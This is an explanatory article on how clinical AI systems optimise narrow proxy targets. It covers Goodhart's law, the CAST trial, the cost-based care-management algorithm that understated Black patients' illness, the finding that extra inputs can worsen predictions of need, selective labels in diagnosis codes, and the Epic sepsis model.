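# Narrow optimisation in clinical AI: proxy targets, single outcomes and missing patient context

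## What a clinical AI system is trained and used to achieve

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in patient data and produces output that affects patients' care. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools now in use by function. Diagnostic tools read scans and slides, predictive tools estimate the risk of events such as death or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and generative tools draft notes and messages. Operational tools help manage staff and beds, and patient-facing tools check symptoms or monitor people at home. All of them need a goal that a computer can count, such as a diagnosis code, a death within 90 days or minutes of typing saved. Patients and clinicians usually care about something broader, so the software can make care worse even when it does exactly what its developers built it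 to do.

### From patient records to a decision

A hospital might want to know which patients will need help after they go home. "Need for help" is a construct, the thing the model's users want to know about, and the patient record has no field for it. The developers would therefore choose something that is recorded, such as an unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days. This is the model's target, or label, and it is also a proxy because it stands in for the construct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives hospital readmission as a typical proxy for "quality of care", and calls an imperfect fit between a proxy and its construct proxy-construct mismatch.

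Social scientists traditionally decide what construct they want to measure, design a test for it and then collect the data. Developers of predictive models mostly start with the data. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, and found that they made do with whatever data they already had. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, simple, predictable, portable and feasible with the time and resources available. If a target failed one of these criteria, they replaced it or combined several outcomes into one. Predictability needs the most scrutiny, because it favours targets that a model can predict well over targets that matter. Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues (2025), in *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the needs of billing, reporting and communication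 shape much of what hospitals record.

Next the developers fit the model, using a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a formula until its outputs match the labels of thousands of past patients as closely as possible. For a new patient, the formula then gives a risk score, such as a 22% chance of returning within 30 days. Fitting does not distinguish causes from other correlations. In an example from Anadria and colleagues, nurses encourage families to visit the patients who look most ill, so a model may learn to associate family visits with death even though the visits do not cause it.

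Developers usually check two properties of the score, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients, usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returned has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will return. A score can do well on one property and poorly on the other. For example, halving every patient's score does not change the ranking or the AUROC, but it makes a well-calibrated score underestimate risk by a factor of two.

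Then the hospital sets a threshold, the score at which somebody acts. Suppose that a nurse visits every patient with a risk of 20% or more. In the hospital's test data, 150 of 1,000 patients returned; 300 patients scored above the threshold, and 90 of those were among the 150. Decision curve analysis, a standard way to judge such a rule, computes a net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

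Here $p$ is the threshold. A threshold of 20% makes $p/(1-p)$ equal to 0.25, which means accepting four needless visits to reach one patient who would otherwise have come back. The rule scores 0.09 − 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0375. Visiting nobody scores 0 and visiting everybody scores −0.0625, so the rule looks worth using.

That sum assumes that a return to hospital is the event to prevent and that a nurse's visit prevents it. AUROC, calibration and net benefit cannot test the first assumption, because they all compare the score with the same label, and they do not test the second either. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* makes the second point about AUROC, which measures how well a model separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients but not whether acting on the output helps them.

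### Three places to look for the objective

This hospital's "AI to reduce readmissions" involves more than one objective. The developers chose a training target, somebody chose a rule that turns scores into visits, and the hospital has its own aims. Any of these can be too narrow while the others are fine.

A hospital may sincerely want its patients to recover and may pay for plenty of nurses. But if the AI system's training target is whether patients return to that hospital, the training data count a patient who dies at home ten days after discharge as a success, along with anyone who goes to a different hospital.

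The rule can also fail on its own. It may treat all errors alike. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a diagnostic system that reaches the highest accuracy by getting harmless lesions right while occasionally missing a cancer. The rule may also attach too weak an action to a good prediction. *From matching to facilitation* (Yaacov, Levi and Peled, 2026) discusses a randomised trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute with 20,707 patients. An AI model read clinical notes to detect when a cancer had progressed, then notified the oncologist of drug trials that matched the tumour's genetics. The model identified the right patients and the notifications arrived, but trial enrolment did not increase. Yaacov and colleagues attribute this to obstacles after the match: consent discussions take 60 to 90 minutes in clinics with 15-to-20-minute slots, trials involve travel and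 extra blood draws, and some patients do not want to take part. This explanation rests largely on their own experience of recruiting patients, and they accept that the trial tested only one way of delivering the information.

A well-calibrated score and a sensible threshold will not help much if the organisation's managers mainly want a lower readmission rate, because they could get one by keeping returning patients in the emergency department without admitting them. Abdelqader and colleagues warn more generally of tools that improve a number administrators value while making work worse for frontline staff.

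### Patient context

All these objectives tend to leave out patient context: the circumstances, other illnesses, abilities, relationships and goals that bear on which care is right for a person. Medicine was debating this omission long before it used machine learning. In *The Need for a New Medical Model*, George Engel (1977), who taught psychiatry and medicine at the University of Rochester, attacked what he called the biomedical model, which explains disease entirely by measurable deviations in the body. He wanted to replace it with a biopsychosocial model that would also consider the patient, the patient's social setting, and the doctors and institutions that society provides to deal with illness.

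Engel argued his case using diabetes, where the biomedical model should be at its strongest. A laboratory can document a lack of insulin, but a person can have this abnormality without being ill. Psychological and social factors influence when the illness appears and whether the person seeks help, and correcting the biochemistry does not necessarily restore the patient to health. Engel also claimed, without giving figures, that a diabetic's insulin requirement can change with how the patient sees the relationship with the doctor. The essay is an argument rather than a study, but its central observation also applies to software. A plan can be sound for the disease but wrong for the person who has it, which researchers call a contextual error.

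Engel called leaving things out "an acceptable strategy in scientific research", especially while good methods for studying the excluded areas were lacking. He saw a problem when the strategy became policy and people forgot what they had left out, and he thought this was most likely where the narrow approach had succeeded most.

### Goodhart's law and the CAST trial

A proxy can become unreliable when people act on it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later paraphrase, which *Building less-flawed metrics* credits to Keith Hoskins, is blunter: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure."

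*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, including the regressional, extremal and adversarial. The regressional mechanism is unavoidable. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest proxy values also tends to select large errors. For example, if health need and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, patients two points above the mean on the proxy average only one point above the mean in need. The extremal mechanism applies when a relationship that held among ordinary cases breaks down among extreme ones. The adversarial mechanism applies when other people respond to the measure to further their own goals.

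Emergency departments are an example of that last kind. American hospitals report the share of patients who leave before a clinician has seen them, and a high share is associated with worse outcomes. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes how departments began stationing clinicians in waiting rooms for brief evaluations once payment and reputation came to depend on this figure. Patients evaluated this way count as seen, but they usually go back to waiting.

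Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining mechanism is causal. An intervention changes the proxy and in doing so breaks its link with the goal. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a medical example that did not involve AI. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature beats starting in the heart's lower chambers run a higher risk of sudden death. Existing drugs suppressed these beats. Nobody had shown that the drugs also saved lives, though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a 500-patient pilot study that was too small to detect any effect on deaths.

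The full trial, which was randomised and double-blind, began enrolling patients in June 1987. Their mean age was 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), and all had at least six premature beats an hour with few or no symptoms. The investigators recruited 2,309 people and first tried to suppress each patient's extra beats with encainide, flecainide or moricizine, checking the result on a portable heart recorder. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to active drug or placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already met the target once, so an initial failure to suppress the beats could not explain the result.

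After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). That is a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count of deaths as 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

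The final analysis did not explain how the drugs killed people, but the statistical lesson does not depend on the mechanism. Premature beats had predicted death among untreated people, but that provided very little evidence about what would happen if a drug removed the beats.

A recent AI model, OVISS, was trained with a similar surrogate. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by collecting rewards, to work out when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. Its developers set a penalty of 20 for a death and a reward of 1 for a reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, another such drug. Twenty dose reductions therefore count as much as one death, before any discounting over time. *ABC’S of AI* raises the possibility that these small rewards add up and make the policy favour lower doses.

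### How an objective can be too narrow, and the case for narrow targets

The ways in which a clinical AI system can aim too narrowly differ in where the mistake lies, and a single tool can suffer from several of them:

- The proxy is a poor one. A widely used American algorithm predicted health costs in order to find the sickest patients, and overlooked Black patients on whom the health system had spent less.
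- Care itself has shaped the label. A diagnosis code exists only if somebody looked for the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how a model can predict such a label accurately and still learn a distorted picture of the illness.
- Users mistake a prediction for a decision. Risk under the treatment that clinicians chose in the past can differ from risk under another treatment, a distinction that *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) takes from earlier work by Coston and colleagues.
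- The system pursues one outcome, such as survival, when the patient also cares about walking, thinking clearly or being at home.
- The goal is efficiency, in money, beds or minutes, and nobody checks what happens to care.
- The system lacks circumstances that would change the right answer, for instance that the patient cannot afford the drug.

A narrow target can still be a sound choice. CAST used narrow endpoints, first death from arrhythmia and then death from any cause. Because deaths are easy to count and hard to dispute, the investigators could see the harm within months. Outsiders can also audit an explicit label by recomputing it, comparing it with other measures of illness and looking for groups of patients in whom it fails. Broader objectives are harder to check in this way because somebody has to decide how much each part counts. The reward in OVISS put deaths and drug doses on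 one scale, and *ABC’S of AI* objects that the weights lack empirical calibration.

Targets have done some good, too. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour limit for emergency department stays, notes that the studies that found perverse effects of such regimes also found genuine improvements. It distinguishes measuring waits, which any department must do to run safely, from imposing a limit on them. Chhabra grants that imperfect metrics can expose bottlenecks and that some of what looks like gaming helps patients. People can also see an explicit target and withdraw it. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* recounts that the US agency that runs Medicare stopped using patients' pain scores in setting hospital payments over concern that this encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids. Chhabra would make every metric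 tied to payment provisional from the start, with periodic review and a simple way to retire it.

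## Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

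Outsiders can rarely explain why a commercial algorithm goes wrong, because they see only its output. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity its developers had trained it to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients.

### What the algorithm did

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All of them had insurance, mostly commercial. For each patient and year, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year.

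Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for enrolment. For anyone above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to the primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

To check the score against need, the researchers used measures of health that did not come from spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions using the diagnosis codes in the medical record. They also looked at blood pressure, cholesterol and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These readings are a useful second check because a diagnosis code depends on a clinician's decision to record it. They still depend partly on access to care, since someone has to order the test.

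### Fair on cost, unequal on illness

The algorithm's score was well calibrated to cost for both Black and White patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have judged it fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26%. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that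 a blood pressure gap of this size implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

The score could be fair on cost but still unequal on illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than on White patients with the same specific conditions. Simple averages hide this gap because Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, and cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). The health system also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

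Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer allocation. They compared White patients above a cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among those who automatically qualified, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on conditions that could only be known after enrolment, so the increase is a measure of the disparity, not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

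### How equal need becomes unequal priority

The mechanism needs very little mathematics. Let $N$ be a patient's need, $C$ the cost of his or her care next year and $g$ the group that the patient belongs to. Suppose that cost rises in proportion to need, but at a rate $k_g$ that differs between groups:

$$C = k_g N + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random variation that averages zero at every score in each group. Now suppose that the score $s$ is perfectly calibrated on cost for everyone, so that patients with score $s$ cost $s$ on average whichever group they are in. It follows that

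$$E[N \mid s, g] = \frac{s}{k_g}$$

At the same score, the group with the lower rate of spending has the higher average need. Predicting cost more accurately will not close this gap, because the formula already assumes perfect calibration. Under this simple model, the figures at the 97th percentile, 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients, would mean that the health system spent about 79 cents on a Black patient for every dollar it spent on an equally ill White patient.

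In an invented example, Ruth and Daniel each have five equally severe chronic conditions, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of $10,000 or more. Ruth lives near the hospital and sees several specialists, so the algorithm predicts $12,000. Daniel lives two hours away and loses a day's pay for each appointment, so it predicts $8,000. Both predictions prove correct, but only Ruth gets a place, even though Daniel may well have a greater need for a nurse to help organise his care. At $1,600 per condition, he would need seven conditions to qualify.

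The same thing can happen to anyone, of any race, who uses less care than they need. Obermeyer and colleagues list several barriers that poor patients face even with insurance, including distance, transport, jobs, child care and not knowing when to seek help. They also think that race affects spending directly, through discrimination, distrust and the relationship between doctor and patient. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

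Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a more general definition that does not assume proportional costs. Take the best possible prediction of the proxy, using all the inputs $X$ and the patient's group $G$. The proxy is biased if patients from two groups $a$ and $b$ who have the same prediction still differ in average need:

$$E\big[N \mid E[C \mid X,G],\, G=a\big] \neq E\big[N \mid E[C \mid X,G],\, G=b\big]$$

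The definition starts from the best possible prediction, so it separates faults in the label from faults in the model. It also shows the risk in fitting a separate model for each group, which developers may do when a single model predicts cost less well for one of them. Separate models make the predictions fairer on cost, but they can introduce unfairness on need if cost is a biased proxy.

Nobody observes need directly, so the definition is hard to test. Mhasawade and colleagues show that a second proxy can help. If need causes the second proxy, and group membership has no further effect on that proxy among people with the same need, then a disparity in the proxy implies a disparity in need. Without further assumptions, a disparity in need does not imply one in the proxy, because a noisy proxy can hide a real disparity. In the hospital study, the second proxy was the count of chronic conditions.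 This count may also be biased, but if Black patients' conditions were more likely to go unrecorded, the true gap in illness would be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

Label bias also affects scores that don't involve costs. Coots, Linn and colleagues review several in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. Black Americans have higher rates of heart failure, so a score that omits it can understate their overall risk. Its successor, the pooled cohort equations, also omitted heart failure, but the American Heart Association's more recent PREVENT equations include it. Another model predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a lower life expectancy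 on average, for reasons that include income and where people live, so the model may partly predict social disadvantage rather than the benefit of screening.

### What happened when the researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then tested each model on patients it had not seen in training and looked at who scored at or above the 97th percentile.

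| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly by the usual measures of prediction. The one trained on chronic conditions captures nearly as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). But the proportion of Black patients in its top group is almost twice as high (26.7% against 14.1%). A developer comparing only predictive performance could reasonably have chosen any of these labels without noticing how much the choice affected the racial makeup of the top group.

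Doctors could have corrected for the original algorithm, since they saw other information and helped decide who enrolled, but they changed little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The reasons may be partly administrative, because eligibility also depended on things like which clinic a patient attended.

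The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. That is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity in scores, but nobody had yet enrolled patients using the new index and followed them to see whether it improved their health.

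At the time of publication, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to put better labels into a future version. Later evidence about tools of this type is limited. Coots and colleagues still describe predicting future medical expenses as a common way to choose patients for care management, but their source is the 2019 study, not a new survey. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a healthcare data scientist in late 2023 who said developers in the industry commonly train separate models for outcomes such as cost and readmission and then combine the predictions into one score, but this is one person's impression. Neither paper estimates how many health systems still rank patients by cost alone or reports how the manufacturer's corrected label performed in use.

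### Why more data can make things worse

Giving a model more information about each patient may not compensate for having no better label than cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that extra inputs can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is a proxy. The paper responds to a common view in machine learning that extra inputs are harmless because the model will ignore any that don't help. This is generally right for the label the model is trained to predict, but it can be wrong for the quantity that the label stands in for.

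Let $X$ be the inputs already in the model and $Z$ an additional one. The smaller model predicts $m(X) = E[C \mid X]$, and the larger one predicts $m(X,Z) = E[C \mid X,Z]$. Put need and cost on the same scale and compare how well the two models predict need. The difference between their mean squared errors is

$$E\big[(m(X,Z)-N)^2\big] - E\big[(m(X)-N)^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(m(X,Z) \mid X)\big] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(m(X,Z), N \mid X)\big]$$

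This follows from expanding both squares, which cancels the $N^2$ terms. Among patients with the same $X$, $m(X,Z)$ averages to $m(X)$, so the remaining terms reduce to a variance and a covariance. If the right-hand side is positive, the additional input makes predictions of need worse.

The variance term measures how much $Z$ spreads out the predictions for patients who otherwise look identical, and it cannot be negative. The covariance term measures whether this spread follows real differences in need. The larger model is worse if the spread is unrelated to need or runs in the wrong direction. If the spread runs in the right direction, the larger model is better only when the covariance is more than half the variance.

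In another invented case, a group of patients have identical health records and each needs $10,000 worth of care. Half have generous insurance and will cost $12,000, and the other half have poor insurance and will cost $8,000. A model without insurance data predicts $10,000 for everybody, which happens to match what they need. Adding insurance data makes the cost predictions perfect, but each one is then wrong by $2,000 as an estimate of need.

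Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for models in which the prediction changes linearly with $Z$. Under this rule, $Z$ should be left out if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, it goes up with the proxy and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. Their main illustration comes from criminal justice. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences to reach that number. They may therefore be less likely to offend again, but they are more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will raise this person's score because of the neighbourhood, when the score should be lowered to reflect their risk of offending.

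They then tested the idea on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the hospital's records without exposing patients. They compared two models that predicted future cost. The larger one used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, while the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The data are synthetic and the test relies on one measure of need, so the result shows that the problem can arise in realistic data but not how often it does.

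More inputs do help when cost equals need plus an error unrelated to any of the inputs, because the best prediction of cost is then the best prediction of need plus a constant. It is hard to know whether this condition holds, because developers can calculate how an input relates to cost but usually lack the data to calculate how it relates to need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller group of patients, even one too small to train a model on. Where this is impossible, they suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions and checking whether the choice of inputs changes.

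The more direct remedy is to train on the true outcome wherever someone has recorded it. The title of a later paper by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, two members of the hospital study's team, fits the care-management algorithm, which predicted cost when its users wanted to predict need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite that paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), among the evidence that replacing a proxy with the true label, when feasible, has reduced racial inequities and improved performance.

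### How developers settle on a target

Using cost as the label was standard practice across the industry, not one company's mistake. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

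Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with data scientists help to explain how a target survives in this way. Developers often start by adopting a target because earlier projects used it, which the researchers call piggybacking. This saves time and makes results comparable, but it carries over any flaw in the original. When developers later adjust the target, they are stricter about predictive performance than about validity, the extent to which the target measures what they want to know. One data scientist would not go ahead with a project unless the AUROC reached 0.7, but none described a similar cut-off for validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance can be summarised in one number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence.

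The pressure to choose a target that is easy to predict is clearest in a project on diabetes complications. The data scientist first chose a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function closely related to biomarkers already in the data. The new target was easier partly because some of the inputs were almost part of its definition. The project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and the data scientist said this weakness would have mattered more in a clinic.

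Some interviewees were more careful. When Guerdan and colleagues asked how they would predict "medical acuity", one objected to using length of stay, because crowding and staffing can keep a patient in an emergency department for twelve hours whatever the illness. Another abandoned a model that accurately predicted coeliac disease test results, after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone.

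The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, and eight of the fifteen participants worked in education, so the study cannot show how common any of this is. It does suggest that bad targets can come from a series of sensible compromises. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams set a minimum standard for validity, as well as for performance, before they look for a target. They advise against fixing the target in advance, because developers often discover a target's flaws only by working with the data.

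### When cost is the right target

Every available target is a proxy, including the alternatives that Obermeyer and colleagues tried. A count of chronic conditions, for example, gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Even a perfect measure of need would be a proxy here, because the programme should go to the people it would help most, and health systems simply assume that these are the people with the greatest need. The objection to cost must therefore be that it differs from need systematically, depending on who can get care. Using it as the target moves programme places away from people who already have trouble getting care. Random error unrelated to the inputs would not do this, as the result about noise shows.

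Cost also has advantages. Insurers record it for everyone they cover, it combines many kinds of illness on one scale, and it correlates strongly with health. It is also the right thing to predict for some decisions, such as budgeting for next year's insurance claims. That prediction should reflect that some groups will use less care than they need, or the budget will be wrong. Cost would also be a reasonable basis for choosing patients if equally ill people cost about the same regardless of their circumstances. A health system can partly check this by comparing spending among patients with similar illnesses.

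Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was also a reasonable choice for care management, because the programme was partly meant to save money. But patients with high costs do not necessarily offer high savings. A programme's savings on a patient are the cost without it minus the cost with it, so someone who needs an expensive drug every month may offer none. The evidence they review suggests that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a better label than total cost, even for a manager who cares only about the budget. In the researchers' experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of the avoidable spending than the model trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%) and put more Black patients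 in the top group (21.0% against 14.1%).

The harm a biased label does should be assessed separately from the size of the bias. Coots and colleagues argue that people should judge algorithms by their effects on patients, and give an example of a large statistical flaw with small consequences. They compared two models for deciding who should have a blood test for diabetes, one that included race and one that left it out. The model without race was badly miscalibrated for several groups, yet including race increased the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%. The models gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and most of the others were close to the threshold for testing, where a test does about as much good as harm. The estimate used a deliberately simplified measure of benefit.

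Errors matter more in care management, because places are limited and a place given to a healthier patient is unavailable to a sicker one. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who would get a place but did not estimate how much health people lost by missing out, which depends on how well the programme would have worked for them.

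## Training labels that record what clinicians did

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the cost label by counting chronic conditions, which they took from diagnosis codes. A code is a more direct sign of illness than a bill, but it exists only if the patient notices something and seeks care, and a clinician then suspects the disease, orders a test and records the result. Test results and drug orders also reflect both illness and clinicians' decisions. A positive blood culture is evidence of infection, but an order for the culture or for antibiotics is evidence that a clinician already suspected one.

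Let $D = 1$ if a patient has the disease and $S = 1$ if somebody tests for it. Suppose that the test is accurate and that the record treats everyone else as healthy. The label $L$ is then 1 only for patients who are both ill and tested, so for patients with inputs $X$

$$P(L=1 \mid X) = P(S=1 \mid X) \times P(D=1 \mid X, S=1)$$

A model trained on recorded diagnoses predicts the chance that a person both has the disease and was tested for it. Suppose 10% of people in each of two towns have a disease, and doctors test a random 80% of people in one town and 40% in the other. The records will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model that fits these records perfectly will rate the first town's residents as twice as likely to be ill, and it will look well calibrated in any check that uses the same records.

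Developers can instead drop the untested patients, but then they know the outcome only for people someone chose to test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is why the data scientist gave up on predicting coeliac disease, as doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, though researchers studying diagnostic tests had known about a closely related problem, verification bias, for decades.

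Excluding untested patients from the training data does no harm if doctors decide whom to test using only information that is also in the model's inputs, because patients with identical inputs would then have the same risk whether or not they were tested. In practice, doctors also see signs that are usually missing from those inputs, such as a patient being grey and sweating.

### Who gets a stroke diagnosis

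Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used patients' past records to predict who would receive a diagnosis of stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as a neurologist would expect, but also an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. These last four have little obvious connection with blood flow to the brain, but they all appear in the records of people who go to the doctor.

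Someone who gets a colonoscopy and sees a doctor about a blocked sinus will probably also go to hospital if an arm goes numb for ten minutes. Another person with the same numb arm may wait at home until it passes and never receive a diagnosis code. The model therefore seems to predict a mixture of having a stroke and seeking care for one. The "moral hazard" in the title is economists' term for using more care because insurance pays for it. A health system that used the model to choose patients for stroke prevention would tend to favour people who already used a lot of care, much as the cost label did.

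A list of predictors is suggestive but not conclusive. A colonoscopy, for example, may predict stroke partly because patients who have had one tend to be older, unless the model fully accounts for age. Better evidence that stroke codes miss strokes comes from *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014), which linked hospital admissions for stroke in nine US states to earlier emergency visits after which the patient was sent home. According to MPR News' *ER docs more likely to miss signs of stroke in young* (2014), the study covered nearly 200,000 stroke patients at more than 1,000 hospitals, and nearly 13% of them had visited an emergency department in the previous 30 days. Doctors were much more likely to miss strokes in patients under 45.

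Some of those earlier visits must have been for something else, so 13% overstates this kind of miss, but the figure also leaves out people whose strokes no hospital ever diagnosed. In training data from the first visits, the missed strokes would be labelled as non-strokes. Because doctors miss strokes more often in young patients, a model trained on those labels would tend to underestimate young patients' risk in particular.

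Missing tests are harder to correct for because doctors don't reliably test the patients at highest risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors looking for heart attacks test many low-risk patients while leaving many high-risk patients untested. The doctors use too simple a model of risk and put too much weight on symptoms that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. To confirm this, the researchers used differences in testing rates between hospital shifts. A patient who arrives during a low-testing shift may go untested for reasons unrelated to risk, so these differences help show what happens to untested patients who would have been tested on another shift.

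### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic record software many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes, so that staff can start treating sepsis sooner. It is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs whose weights training keeps small. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

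Epic took the label for its sepsis model from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers who ran the first independent test of the model objected that it had in effect been trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, although an early warning is meant to catch sepsis they have not yet recognised. The inputs raised a similar problem because they included antibiotics, so a patient who had just received them for suspected sepsis could get a higher score.

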